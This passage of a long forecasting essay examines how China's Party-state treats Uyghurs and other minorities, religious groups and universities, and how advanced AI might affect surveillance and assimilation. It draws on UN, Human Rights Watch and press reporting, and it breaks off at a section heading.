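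The practice of punishing people in one area of life for an offense in another is more likely to survive into an AI-rich China. A man on the defaulter list for an unpaid debt can't fly, for example. Some state schools went further than the rules allowed and turned away children whose parents were on the list. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools with a compulsory Mandarin curriculum. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected COVID-19 patient. These cases were rare, and Chinese media criticized several of the pandemic listings as arbitrary. But they show how easily officials can use penalties designed for fraud against parents who boycott a school or people who post a video.

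Daum worries mainly about the laws themselves, since social credit can only be as fair as the laws it enforces. If the Party made more kinds of speech or association illegal, the same agencies could punish them through the same lists. The government's 2021 draft list of penalties already included losing access to some government benefits. That is a modest threat to most people today because they live on their wages. If AI took their jobs and they lived on state payments, an official who could suspend those payments would have far more power over them than one who can stop them from boarding a plane.

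## Xinjiang and the assimilation of ethnic minorities

Xinjiang, a north-western region that covers a sixth of China, is where the Party has come closest to watching and punishing a whole population. In 1953 more than 75% of the people there were Uyghurs, who are mostly Muslim and speak a Turkic language, and 7% were Han, the majority in China as a whole. Uyghurs are now about 45% and Han about 42%, according to OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office's assessment of the region. The shares changed mainly because Han people moved there, some encouraged by government incentives.

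### From riots to camps

In July 2009, Uyghurs rioted in Ürümqi after Han workers at a factory in southern China killed two Uyghurs in a brawl. Officials said 197 people died, most of them Han. In October 2013, three Uyghurs drove a car into a crowd beside Tiananmen Square. In March 2014, attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming, far from Xinjiang, and in May bombers killed 39 at a market in Ürümqi.

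That month the government launched a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism, which it linked to religious extremism and separatism. It had some reason to worry, since some Uyghurs were also fighting alongside armed groups in Afghanistan and Syria. By 2019 the government claimed to have arrested 12,995 terrorists. This figure is hard to interpret because Chinese law defines extremism broadly enough to cover an "abnormal" beard.

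In August 2016 the Party moved Chen Quanguo from Tibet to run Xinjiang. He built a dense network of street-corner police stations, as he had in Tibet. From the spring of 2017, officials sent huge numbers of people to camps for political education.

Beijing has never published the number of people held in the camps. Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression* gives estimates of up to one million, out of about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Some researchers have suggested as many as 1.8 million. *United National Office of High Commission of Human Right's report*, a summary of the UN assessment by the charity René Cassin, gives a figure of up to 20% of adults.

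The best local evidence is the Xinjiang Police Files, which a hacker took from police computers in two counties. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher, published them with a group of news organizations in May 2022. They include photographs of more than 2,800 detainees and orders to shoot people who tried to escape. Records from Konasheher, a mostly Uyghur county in the south, suggest that more than 12% of its adults were in a camp or prison in 2017 and 2018. The same rate among all of Xinjiang's Turkic Muslims would mean about 1.2 million people detained, though the police were probably harsher in the south than elsewhere.

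The UN office examined these files along with four other leaks. It judged some of the documents highly likely to be authentic, could not verify others, and never used any document as its only source for a finding. Several kinds of consistent evidence support the estimate of about a million, but the exact number is uncertain.

### How the police platform chose people

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a computer system run by the Xinjiang police, identified people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officers used with it, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered the app. Without a password or access to the central system, they learned what tasks the app gave officers but little about how the platform analysed its data.

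The platform collected data from cameras, checkpoints and "wifi sniffers", which record the identifying numbers of nearby phones. It also used records of parcels, electricity use and visits to petrol stations, where drivers had to swipe their ID cards. Officials visited people's homes and entered details such as a person's height, blood type, car, bank account and religious status, which the system linked to the person's ID number.

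Much of the platform seems to have worked by simple rules. It sent an alert when people bought petrol for a car registered to someone else, used an unusual amount of electricity, left their registered area without permission, or stayed abroad "too long". The app treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and prompted officers to look out for people who avoided using their front door. A person could also trigger an alert because a relative had a new phone number.

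The alert went to an officer as an "investigative mission". The officer questioned the person or their family, often checked their phone, and reported whether the police should investigate further. When the system recognized someone at a checkpoint, officers might have to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately. The app also scored officials on how well they completed these tasks, and officials who seemed disloyal risked detention themselves.

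One woman told Human Rights Watch that police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. The app had come with the phone, which he had bought abroad. She sent a receipt to prove it, but the authorities still took him to a camp.

According to a classified bulletin that journalists published in November 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and put another 706 in criminal detention. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees that also links the platform to the camps.

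Better AI would probably have recognized that borrowing a car was harmless. But it would not have helped people the police wanted to find, such as a man who preached without permission, and it might have found more of them.

### Prisons, jobs, schools and births

In December 2019 officials announced that everyone in the camps had "graduated". ChinaFile's *The Global Cost of Ignoring Xinjiang* (2026), by two Uyghur rights advocates, accepts that detention in the camps fell after peaking in 2019, but describes a parallel campaign of prosecutions, often on broad security charges. Xinjiang's prosecutors reported charging more than 540,000 people between 2017 and 2021. Some were ordinary criminals, and not all were Uyghurs, but in 2017 the region accounted for about a fifth of China's arrests, with less than 2% of its population.

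Officials also move rural people into factory and farm jobs, a policy they describe as poverty relief. A 2020 white paper reported an average of 2.76 million such transfers a year, a figure that includes seasonal work and probably counts some people more than once. The UN office found that the schemes could "involve elements of coercion", according to *Five key allegations in the UN's Xinjiang report*. Many workers may have wanted the wages, but it is hard to refuse an official's job offer when the authorities are sending your neighbours to camps.

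The number of children boarding at Xinjiang's schools rose from about 498,000 in 2017 to about 880,000 in 2019, according to official figures that Zenz compiled. Some of the children had a parent in detention. The schools taught in Mandarin, so boarding separated many children from their language as well as their families.

According to the government's own yearbooks, Xinjiang's birth rate roughly halved in two years, from 15.9 births per thousand people in 2017 to 10.7 in 2018 and 8.1 in 2019. The national rate fell much less. In 2018 Xinjiang carried out 243 sterilizations per 100,000 people, compared with 32 in China as a whole. Beijing says it had begun to apply birth limits equally to all ethnic groups, and that women were marrying later and choosing smaller families. This might account for a gradual decline, but it is a poor explanation for a fall this sudden, which came while officials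 were detaining people for having too many children.

### The UN finding and the argument over genocide

In a report released on 31 August 2022, minutes before High Commissioner Michelle Bachelet's term ended, the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions in Xinjiang "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity" (Radio Free Asia, *UN human rights chief issues damning report on Chinese abuses in Xinjiang*, 2022). The office interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom had been detainees or staff in Xinjiang's facilities. It found "patterns of torture" in accounts of the camps from 2017 to 2019 (South China Morning Post, *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*).

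Beijing rejected the assessment. It calls the camps vocational centres for people who had committed minor offences, and says it was fighting terrorism within the law. It also points out that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since 2016, that 2.3 million people there escaped poverty between 2014 and 2018, and that rural incomes rose by 10.8% in 2021.

Those figures may well be right, and some Uyghurs are surely better off. But higher incomes do not explain why people in vocational centres could not leave. Locking up a tenth of the adults would probably reduce terrorism even if the police chose badly, so the lack of attacks is not evidence that they chose the right people.

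The United States determined in January 2021 that China was committing genocide. Nearly a dozen Western parliaments have made similar determinations, according to an exile group quoted in Asianet Newsable's *ETGE Urges APEC Leaders to Confront Xi Jinping Over Uyghur Genocide*. Nobody has produced evidence of mass killing in Xinjiang, but genocide doesn't require it. The 1948 Genocide Convention also covers preventing births and forcibly transferring children, if done with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part.

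The disagreement over whether to call China's treatment of the Uyghurs genocide is mainly about intent. People who use the word infer intent to destroy the group from the combination of sterilizations, family separation and detention. Others think the Party wants Uyghurs to go on living as loyal, Mandarin-speaking citizens, and the drafters of the Genocide Convention left out the destruction of a culture. Beijing notes that the Uyghur population grew by about 16% between 2010 and 2020, but most of that growth came before births collapsed. The UN human rights office did not conclude that China had committed genocide.

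The second interpretation of the Party's intent may be more useful for forecasting. A government that wanted to assimilate the Uyghurs could want to do the same to Tibetans and Mongolians, while one that wanted to get rid of the Uyghurs in particular might leave other peoples alone.

### Xinjiang in 2025 and 2026

Xinjiang looks more normal than it did in 2018. Police have removed many checkpoints, many tourists visit, and Western hotel chains are expanding there. A ChinaFile article criticizes governments that once spoke plainly about the region for now saying little.

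Many people detained in the earlier campaign are still in prison. Rahile Omer, whose photograph is in the Xinjiang Police Files, was 14 when the police detained her. The World Uyghur Congress, an exile organization, says she died in prison during a 12-year sentence, according to The Tribune's *WUC raises alarm over China's global surveillance network*. The authorities blamed a heart condition. Human Rights Watch says in *China* (2026) that a decade of severe repression amounts to crimes against humanity.

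The government is also writing its controls into ordinary law. From 1 December 2026, a Xinjiang regulation will ban anyone from drawing children into religion. It will also make atheism and the Chinese language part of the education that families are expected to give. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) says schools, police and courts will enforce the regulation and parents can face legal consequences.

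### One nation and one language

China officially recognizes 56 ethnic groups. The 55 minorities number about 125 million people, or 8.89% of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's law on ethnic affairs takes effect* (2026). In the 1950s the Party adopted a Soviet model that gave larger minorities nominally autonomous regions. The 1984 autonomy law provided for teaching in minority languages and warned against Han chauvinism.

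Some Chinese scholars came to believe that this model had helped to break up the Soviet Union. In 2011 Hu Angang and Hu Lianhe proposed a "second generation" of ethnic policies that would weaken separate identities. Hu Lianhe later became a Party official, and in August 2018 he defended the Xinjiang policy before a UN committee in Geneva.

Xi Jinping's policy toward ethnic minorities is to "forge" a common consciousness of the Chinese nation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's New Ethnic Unity Law* (2026) explains that the Chinese word for "forge" refers to casting metal, and traces the policy to a Party conference in 2014, before the internment camps in Xinjiang. The Party added the phrase to its charter in 2017.

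In Tibetan areas the authorities have closed many village schools and sent children to board in towns, where they learn mostly in Mandarin. Tibet Action Institute, a campaign group, estimated in 2021 that 800,000 to 900,000 Tibetans aged 6 to 18 were boarding, more than three-quarters of the age group. In 2023 three UN experts put the number at about a million. Beijing says that boarding is voluntary and that families live too far apart for local schools. Many herders do live far apart, but distance does not explain why the schools teach mostly in Mandarin.

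In Inner Mongolia, officials announced in 2020 that schools would switch to Mandarin textbooks for literature, politics and history. Parents kept their children at home and protested. The police hunted for protesters, and the Party then purged ethnic Mongolian officials who had not supported the change firmly enough. Fear of violence cannot explain the policy, because the region had no terrorist campaign, and Mongolians were a minority there, most of whom already spoke Mandarin.

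On 12 March 2026 the national legislature adopted the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress by 2,756 votes to three, with three abstentions, according to JURIST's *China passes ‘ethnic unity’ law critics say threatens minority rights*. It took effect on 1 July. *Ethnic Unity Law Enforces Mandatory Assimilation* (Nye, 2026) describes its provisions. Schools must teach in Mandarin from preschool, and local governments must use housing and planning to encourage ethnic groups to live together. Parents must teach their children to love the Party and must not give them ideas that harm ethnic unity. Officials who fail to enforce the law face punishment, and one article extends liability to people abroad.

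Nye thinks that parents who privately teach unapproved history would break the law. The wording allows that reading, since officials decide what harms unity, but it is too early to know how strictly they will apply it. The law's defenders say it protects minority traditions. Voice for Tibet's *China passes ethnic minority law, which prioritizes Mandarin* quotes a China Daily editorial that calls it "misleading" to claim that minorities must choose between development and their culture. That is a good argument for teaching everyone Mandarin, but it does not justify dropping minority languages. A critic of the law makes this point in Manila Bulletin's *China adopts an ethnic unity law that critics say will cement assimilation* (2026), saying that an inclusive policy would let children speak two languages.

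### Does repression end when assimilation succeeds?

Some evidence supports the hopeful forecast that the Party will stop repressing minorities once they have assimilated. China's 10 million Manchus, whose ancestors ruled the country until 1912, have almost all lost their language, and they face no special security campaign. The Zhuang, the largest minority at about 20 million, also live fairly peacefully. In Xinjiang, the camps shrank after the authorities decided that the campaign had worked.

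But the Party decides when a group has assimilated enough, and it has raised the standard. Mongolians were a model minority for decades, and many spoke Mandarin, before the 2020 textbook change. The Hui are Muslims who speak Chinese and live all over the country, yet the government has removed domes and minarets from their mosques in a campaign against foreign religious influence.

If the campaign did end this way, the beneficiaries would mostly be people who no longer minded. A Uyghur born in 2040 who speaks only Mandarin and has never prayed may live comfortably and feel no loss. Her grandparents would have suffered for that comfort, and she could not easily learn what they had lost, because the state would write her textbooks.

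### AI translation and the cost of difference

AI could remove most of the practical reasons for making everyone speak Mandarin. A Uyghur farmer could talk to a Han doctor through a translating earpiece, and a court could hear a case in Tibetan without a human interpreter. Children in remote valleys could have excellent AI tutors in their own language, so they would not need to go to boarding school. If AI did most of the work, nobody would need to speak Mandarin to get a job, and a rich state could relieve poverty without moving farmers into factories.

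The weakness of this forecast is that cost was not why the policy changed. China ran schools in Mongolian and Uyghur when it was very poor and dropped them after it became much richer. The official explanation of the 2026 law, as Nye quotes it, is that ethnic policy should be judged first by whether it strengthens what the Chinese nation has in common. Translation software would help people who speak different languages cooperate, but it would not make them feel they belong to one nation. If every village had good AI tutors, distance would no longer be a plausible reason for the Party to keep Tibetan children in boarding schools.

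AI would also reduce the labour that assimilation requires. For the Xinjiang campaign, the state sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor households. Human Rights Watch quotes one who said that his colleagues' eyes were "tired and reddened" from keeping up with the platform, and in 2019 the organisation doubted that the authorities could sustain so much labour. Anthropic expects frontier AI to make the Xinjiang methods cheaper to maintain and more pervasive. Software that understands spoken Uyghur, including the farmer's translation earpiece, could report what parents say to their children, which would let officials enforce the law's rules on family teaching without being in the house.

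The need for workers has also restrained the police. Human Rights Watch found that the Xinjiang authorities restricted people's movement to different degrees, partly because the economy needed most of them to travel for work. If the economy did not need them, the authorities could confine a whole district with little economic loss. Wealth and AI would therefore make both tolerance and assimilation easier, and the choice between them would depend on what the leaders wanted. The textbooks and the new law suggest that, under Xi, they want assimilation.

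### Minorities in a very large future

In a 2025 essay on a CCP-dominated future, Oscar Delaney argues that the fate of today's minorities should count for little in judging that future. He imagines trillions of people, some of them conscious beings that run on computers. Nearly all would probably be culturally Han, because the Party would have assimilated the minorities or would include few of them when it settled space. He calls today's persecution deeply tragic but thinks it would matter little in the total if every being's welfare counts equally. He notes that people who value diversity or rights for their own sake would judge this future more harshly.

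The arithmetic is right if the future is that large and that uniform. However, minorities would be a tiny share partly because the Party had assimilated them, so under this argument the persecution would get less weight because it had succeeded. Trillions of people in distant places would also be unlikely to stay alike for long. New languages and religions would develop, and some digital minds might want things no human has wanted. If even 1% of ten trillion beings belonged to such groups, they would number 100 billion, about 800 times China's minority population today.

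How a government treats its minorities now is an imperfect guide to how it would treat these new ones. Real attacks, a long border and the memory of the Soviet collapse partly explain the Party's conduct in Xinjiang, and none of these would apply to a digital mind. The Party has tolerated groups that are only nominally different, such as the Manchus and Zhuang. It has been much harsher towards people whose language, faith or history gives them a loyalty that competes with loyalty to the nation as the Party defines it. On that record, a distant settlement that wanted to choose its own leaders, or digital minds that asked for rights as a group, would be in more danger than individuals with unusual tastes.

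## Religion and rival systems of belief

The Party's policy of Sinicization, under which authorities removed the domes from Hui mosques, also applies to Han Christians, Buddhists and Taoists. It requires religions to conform to Party leadership and to Chinese culture as the Party defines it. Han believers have mostly escaped the mass internment that Uyghurs suffered, so their treatment is a better guide to how the Party handles belief when it isn't also worried about separatism.

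### How many people believe

Only about 10% of Chinese adults said they had a religion in a large 2018 survey, according to *Measuring Religion in China* (2023) by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In another survey that year, 33% said they believed in Buddha or a bodhisattva (an enlightened being who helps others), and 47% said they believed in feng shui. The Chinese word for religion, *zongjiao*, suggests an organised faith, so someone who burns incense at a temple every month may truthfully say she has no religion.

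Christians are harder to count. In surveys, about 2% of adults, or 20 million people, called themselves Christian, while 7% said they believed in Jesus or the Catholic God, though many of them also believed in other deities. In 2018 the government counted 38 million Protestants and 6 million Catholics, more than twice the number who called themselves Christian in surveys, so some Christians are probably hiding their faith from interviewers. Pew found no clear sign that the Christian share had grown since 2010.

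Most belief in China, then, has no membership list and no leader. The Party's rules are mainly aimed at the part that does.

### How Sinicization works

The Chinese government recognises five religions: Buddhism, Taoism, Islam, Catholicism and Protestantism. Each has at least one national association that answers to the Party, and to meet legally a congregation must register its building and use approved clergy. In January 2025, Shanghai's religious affairs bureau published a compilation of the rules, with separate regulations for religious groups, schools, venues, clergy, finances, websites, temporary sites and the pilgrimage to Mecca.

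Xi told a Party conference in May 2015 that religions must become more Chinese, a policy known as Sinicization. In April 2016 he warned another conference about foreigners using religion to infiltrate China, and told Party members to be firm Marxist atheists. Revised Regulations on Religious Affairs took effect in February 2018, and soon after, the Party's United Front Work Department, which manages relations with groups outside the Party, took over the state's religious affairs office. The official religious bodies then adopted five-year Sinicization plans for 2018 to 2022 and 2023 to 2027. The first Protestant plan called for explaining doctrine through core socialist values and for Chinese styles of hymn, clerical dress and church building. Officials in the eastern province of Zhejiang had already taken the crosses off well over a thousand churches between 2014 and 2016.

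In many places officials keep under-18s out of religious classes, and sometimes out of services. A religion that cannot teach children has to recruit each generation as adults, so this rule may weaken religion more in the long run than any change to the buildings.

The newest rules cover religion online. Measures issued in December 2021 require a licence to publish religious teaching on the internet, and only an organisation headed by a mainland Chinese citizen can get one. A code for clergy followed in September 2025. Zhu (2025), in *Holy Firewalls*, translated all 18 articles for Bitter Winter, a magazine critical of Beijing. Clergy may preach only on licensed platforms, and not by livestream, short video or group chat. They also may not use the internet to spread religious ideas to minors, ask for donations, or hold baptisms and other rites. The code also applies to what they post on foreign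 websites.

The government has a harsher category, *xie jiao* (usually translated as "evil cult"), for groups outside the five religions. Chinese courts define one as an illegal organisation that deifies its leader, spreads superstition to deceive people, and controls its members. Organising one to obstruct the law normally carries three to seven years in prison, but can carry a life sentence. Much of the definition would fit groups that most governments would call cults, but the Chinese authorities decide which groups it covers.

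### The Party's reasons

China's leaders have historical reasons to worry about religion. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, led by a man who believed he was the younger brother of Jesus, killed 20 million people or more. Foreign missionaries worked in China under treaties that Western powers had imposed by force. More recently, the Catholic Church helped Poles organise against their communist government in the 1980s. The Party also has a doctrinal reason, since Marxists expect religion to die out. But in its basic statement on the subject, issued in 1982, the Party called this a very long process and warned that trying to abolish religion by force would do harm.

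China's constitution protects "normal religious activities", but the government decides which activities count as normal. The Party can say with some justice that tens of millions of people now worship legally, whereas Mao banned religious worship during the Cultural Revolution.

Some of the restrictions address real abuses. In its explanation of the 2025 code, the religious affairs administration complained of clergy who used their status to attract followers and raise money. Cui (2025) prints the full text in *NARA Explains Regulations on Online Conduct of Religious Clergy*. Less than two months before the explanation, the authorities had announced that they were investigating the abbot of Shaolin, China's most famous Buddhist temple, for embezzlement. Li (2025), in *Nation issues online conduct rules for clergy*, a China Daily report, gave the code's aim as keeping order. A ban on fundraising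 fits that aim reasonably well, but a ban on preaching in a group chat fits it only if the preaching itself counts as disorder.

### Falun Gong

Li Hongzhi began teaching Falun Gong, which combines slow exercises with moral and spiritual beliefs, in north-eastern China in 1992. Millions of people took it up, including many Party members. Official estimates ranged from 2 million to 70 million.

On 25 April 1999 about 10,000 Falun Gong followers stood quietly outside the leaders' compound in Beijing to protest against arrests in the nearby city of Tianjin. Their only political demand was to be left alone. But the leadership had not expected them to gather at the centre of power, and that night Jiang Zemin, then the Party's general secretary, wrote to his colleagues that Marxism must be able to defeat Falun Gong. In June the Party set up a special office to deal with the movement, and in July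 the government banned Falun Gong.

The police then pursued individual Falun Gong followers as well as the organisation. They sent followers to labour camps, often without trial, and pressed them to sign statements renouncing their beliefs. Human rights groups have reported torture and many deaths in custody. In 2019 a panel in London, chaired by the barrister Geoffrey Nice, concluded that China had killed Falun Gong prisoners for their organs over many years. Beijing denies this. A campaign group had set up the panel, and much of its evidence was indirect, so the claim about organs is less well supported than the claims of detention and torture.

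### The pope's bishops

Catholics presented a different problem because the pope was a foreign head of state. For decades the Party's Catholic association chose bishops without his consent, and an underground church followed bishops loyal to Rome.

In September 2018 the Vatican and Beijing signed a provisional agreement on appointing bishops. The text is secret, but Chinese bodies evidently propose candidates and the pope approves them. The Vatican recognised seven living bishops whom Beijing had appointed without the pope's consent. The two sides have renewed it three times, most recently in October 2024 for four years.

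Beijing has not always kept to its agreement with the Vatican on appointing bishops. In April 2023 Chinese officials moved a bishop to Shanghai without asking Rome, and Pope Francis approved the move three months later. The agreement's critics, led by Cardinal Joseph Zen of Hong Kong, think the Vatican abandoned Catholics who had suffered for their loyalty. Its defenders answer that every bishop in the country is now in communion with the pope. Both are probably right. The agreement matters for the forecast because the Party accepted a foreigner's veto over religious leaders in China in return for a large say in choosing them, which it could hardly have done if it objected to Catholic belief as such.

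### Churches that will not register

Many Protestants stay out of the official system because they think it gives the government too much control over teaching. Ezra Jin, who had taken part in the 1989 protests before his conversion, founded Zion Church in Beijing in 2007. The authorities closed its premises in 2018 after its leaders refused to install surveillance equipment, according to Christianity Daily's *Detained Chinese Pastor Ezra Jin Receives Bible After Legal Challenge Sets Precedent*. The church moved online, where its services reportedly drew as many as 10,000 people.

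In October 2025, weeks after the new code for clergy, police in several cities detained more than 20 of Zion's leaders and members. They arrested Jin for "illegal use of information networks", which carries up to three years in prison, according to Human Rights Watch. The charges have since changed. The Straits Times' *Families of detained Chinese Christians cling to faith in legal limbo* reports that Wang Cong, a pastor, and seven others face trial for fraud and illegal business. The authorities say she collected about 660,000 yuan (roughly $95,000) in offerings between 2019 and 2025, and that this was fraud because Zion is not registered. Under that reasoning, donors are fraud victims even if they knew which church they were giving to.

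Two other congregations face similar accusations. Gao Quanfu, who has led a church in Xi'an for 40 years, went on trial for fraud on 12 November 2026. The trial ended without a verdict, and prosecutors had reportedly asked for 12 to 13 years in prison, according to Human Rights in China (IBTimes UK's *Chinese Court Holds One-Day Fraud Trial for 70-Year-Old Pastor Over Church Donations*). In October 2026, police arrested the pastor of Jiaquan Church in Beijing. His wife says that in 2023 officials told him the congregation had grown too large and that he could lead "only one church with fewer than 100 people" (IBTimes UK's *Beijing Pastor Xianfeng Edward Cui Charged With Fraud Over Collection Plate Offerings*).

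If her account is accurate, the officials knew about an illegal church and could have closed it, but limited its size instead. So at least some of the tolerance of small churches is deliberate, and better surveillance would do little to a church the police already know about and have decided to leave alone.

Jin went free in July 2026, weeks after Donald Trump raised his case with Xi. The eight others stayed in detention. American pressure evidently helped one famous pastor, but if China needed less from the United States, it would have less reason to respond to such pressure.

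### Who picks the next Dalai Lama

Tibetan Buddhists believe that senior lamas are reborn and that monks can identify the reborn child. The 14th Dalai Lama, who fled to India in 1959 and is now 91, said on 2 July 2025 that the institution would continue after him. Only the Gaden Phodrang Trust, which he set up, may recognise his successor, according to Outlook India's *Dalai Lama Succession*.

Beijing insists on approving the choice of the next Dalai Lama. *Who Gets to Choose the Next Dalai Lama?*, an opinion article by Maan in the exile publication Tibetan Review, sets out its legal case. In 1793 the Qing dynasty introduced a golden urn from which officials drew the names of candidates, and a 2007 regulation requires government approval for every reincarnated lama. A 2025 white paper reports that the state and its Buddhist associations have approved dozens. The urn is a real precedent, but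 Tibetans chose some Dalai Lamas, including the present one, without it. The Dalai Lama replies that a government that rejects religion has no standing to choose a religious leader.

In 1995 the Dalai Lama recognised a six-year-old boy as the Panchen Lama, the second most senior figure in Tibetan Buddhism. Chinese authorities took the boy into custody and appointed another child, and nobody has seen the first in public since (IBTimes UK's *The Ultimate Irony*). The Dalai Lama will probably also have two successors, one chosen by his trust and one by Beijing. A US congressional advisory commission has already urged Washington to recognise only the trust's choice, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala.

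Although the Party is atheist, it wants the institution of the Dalai Lama to continue because Tibetans obey a Dalai Lama, and a loyal one would be useful.

### What the record predicts

In these cases, the Party's treatment of a group has had more to do with who controls it than with what its members believe. Catholics in the official church hold much the same beliefs as those outside it, and a Protestant can read the Bible at home. Jin and another Zion pastor obtained Bibles even in detention, after a lawyer challenged the rules. Falun Gong's exercises had official approval until its followers showed that they could gather on their own.

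With transformative AI, the Party would therefore probably continue to tolerate private belief and attack religious organisations it does not control. That tolerance does not extend to Party members, who may not be religious at all, and the Party allows children little religious teaching. The most dangerous exception is for beliefs the Party has decided are signs of loyalty to an enemy, as with Falun Gong and many Uyghurs. It punishes people for practising these even at home, and AI would make such practice much easier to find.

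The Party's tolerance of quiet believers may be temporary. Its plans aim to change what believers think, and its limits on teaching religion to children would shrink some religions without any arrests. The Party has little need to persecute quiet believers while it expects religion to fade, but it might become less tolerant if religion grew instead.

### Companions, cults and the claims of machines

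New beliefs may form around AI itself. Some people already treat chatbots as friends, partners or spiritual guides, and others think AI systems may deserve moral concern. In April 2026 five Chinese agencies issued rules for services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. The rules took effect on 15 July and exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

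Providers may not generate content that conducts "illegal religious activities" or violates core socialist values. They also may not make users emotionally dependent in ways that damage their real relationships, or offer minors a virtual partner or relative. The measures bar them from aiming to replace social contact or control users' psychology. A provider must file a safety assessment before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

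Religion is a small part of these rules. It appears in a list with pornography, gambling and rumours, and Fudan University's commentary *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) stresses information security and emotional dependence, which also worry many democracies. Xinhua's *China seeks public feedback on draft rules for anthropomorphic AI services* (2025) reported that the December 2025 draft applied its content bans to users as well as providers. The final article binds only providers, so a user who prays with a chatbot does not break the rules, but a company that designs one to lead prayers might.

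Clergy face a stricter rule under the 2025 code, which bars them from preaching with AI. This would presumably stop a pastor from running a digital copy of himself. Zhu reads the rule as a ban on producing any religious content with AI, but the article he translates is narrower and does not rule out a monk checking his sermon with a chatbot.

The rest is inference from these rules and the older cases. The police would probably take little interest in one lonely man's attachment to an AI companion. A companion with ten million devoted users would be more alarming, even if the users never met, because whoever controlled it could give them all the same advice at once. Falun Gong needed years and thousands of volunteers to build that kind of reach. The Party could keep the companion running but treat the company behind it like a religious association, approving its leaders and its doctrine. It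 could then use the companion to influence users, much as it could use a loyal Dalai Lama to influence Tibetan Buddhists.

Small groups could also become harder to control. The Party governs religion largely through clergy, buildings and money, and believers with a good AI teacher would need none of these. A dozen people could run a church using an open model on their own computer, leaving officials no pastor to arrest and no offerings to prosecute as fraud. Officials would then have to monitor homes or control the models, and controlling the models would be easier.

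A movement claiming moral status for AI would pose a different problem for the Party. A lone philosopher arguing that some AI systems can suffer would be no threat, but an association that recruited members, had friends abroad and demanded that the government stop mistreating its AI workers would resemble the organisations the Party has long suppressed. Its demands would also affect the AI labour that produced the state's wealth. Courts might struggle to call the association an evil cult if it had no human leader to deify, but prosecutors could charge its organisers with fraud or disorder, as they have charged pastors. The Party might also decide that some machines deserve protection, though its control over the recognition of reincarnated lamas suggests that it would want to choose which ones.

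## Universities, scholarship and the political training of AI models

How the Party treats a religious congregation depends mostly on who controls it. The state owns nearly all the important universities, so the Party already has control there, and its rules are mainly about what people teach, write and read. Companies that build AI models now work under similar rules, and their models give some evidence of what would happen if most people learned from AI.

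### Seven ideas to keep out of the classroom

On 22 April 2013, five months after Xi took over the Party, its General Office sent officials a secret notice known as Document No. 9. ChinaFile's full translation, *Document 9* (2013), lists seven things officials must resist: Western constitutional democracy, "universal values", civil society, neoliberal economics, Western ideas of journalism, "historical nihilism", and doubts about whether China's reforms are socialist. Constitutional democracy here includes competing parties, independent courts and an army that serves the country instead of a party.

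The notice mainly explains how each of these ideas would weaken the Party, with little argument that most of them are false. According to the notice, civil society, for example, would squeeze the Party out of local leadership. The last item also covers critics on the left who call China's system "state capitalism". In 2018 police detained students from Peking University's Marxist society who had supported factory workers trying to form a union in Shenzhen, even though the students sincerely believed in Marx.

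According to the notice, the seven ideas were spreading through lectures, seminars and university classrooms. In 2013 ChinaFile's editors could not tell whether it represented the whole leadership or one faction. ChinaFile (2023) later concluded that the notice, including its claim that only the Party may interpret history, had set the tone for Xi's rule. In 2014 the journalist Gao Yu, then 70, confessed on television to leaking a secret document, which the Washington Examiner's *Forbidden Thoughts* identifies as the notice. A court sentenced her to seven years in prison, later reduced to five.

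### Presidents, professors and informants

In December 2016 Xi told a national conference that universities must be strongholds of Party leadership and that political education should run through all teaching. A 1998 law already gave the Party the authority to do this by placing the presidents of public universities under their Party committees. Around the start of 2024 several universities, including Tsinghua in Beijing, merged the president's office with the committee's. Since autumn 2023 all undergraduates have had to take a course on Xi Jinping Thought, Xi's official doctrine. In December 2017 the Party approved the first ten institutes to study it, three of them at leading universities.

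Universities also recruit students to report on their lecturers. Xiamen University dismissed the economist You Shengdong in 2018 after students reported his remarks about one of Xi's slogans. A few such cases are enough to make other lecturers careful, since they don't know which student is reporting.

Xu Zhangrun, a law professor at Tsinghua, published an essay in July 2018 attacking the removal of presidential term limits and the cult growing around Xi. The university suspended him the next year. In 2020 he blamed the leadership for the spread of COVID-19. That July the police held him for six days and accused him of paying for sex, which his friends called a smear. Tsinghua fired him the same month.

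Ilham Tohti, a Uyghur economist at Minzu University in Beijing, was more moderate. He ran a website where Uyghurs and Han could discuss Xinjiang, opposed independence, and asked the government to honour its own autonomy law. In September 2014 a court in Ürümqi sentenced him to life in prison for separatism, using his lectures as evidence. Although Xu had insulted the leader, Ilham was punished far more harshly; he had students and an audience among people whose loyalty the Party doubted.

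The Academic Freedom Index, which researchers in Germany and Sweden compile from the judgments of more than 2,000 scholars, rates countries from 0 to 1. China has scored below 0.1 in recent editions, which puts it in the lowest of five bands.

### The approved past

Document No. 9 describes historical nihilism as distorting the Party's history under the guise of reassessing it. Its examples include "rejecting the accepted conclusions on historical events and figures". A historian can therefore commit the offence by correctly rejecting an accepted conclusion that is false.

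Since 2021, slandering China's official heroes and martyrs has been a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. In 2022 a court sentenced the journalist Luo Changping to seven months for mocking Chinese soldiers who froze to death in the Korean War.

Historians have also lost sources. The foreign ministry opened its archive in 2004, and scholars used it to revise the history of China's Cold War diplomacy, but around 2013 the ministry withdrew most of the documents. Archive closures could have a longer effect than book bans, because banned books usually survive abroad and can end up in AI training data, while files that nobody has copied cannot.

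### Does unfree inquiry cost much?

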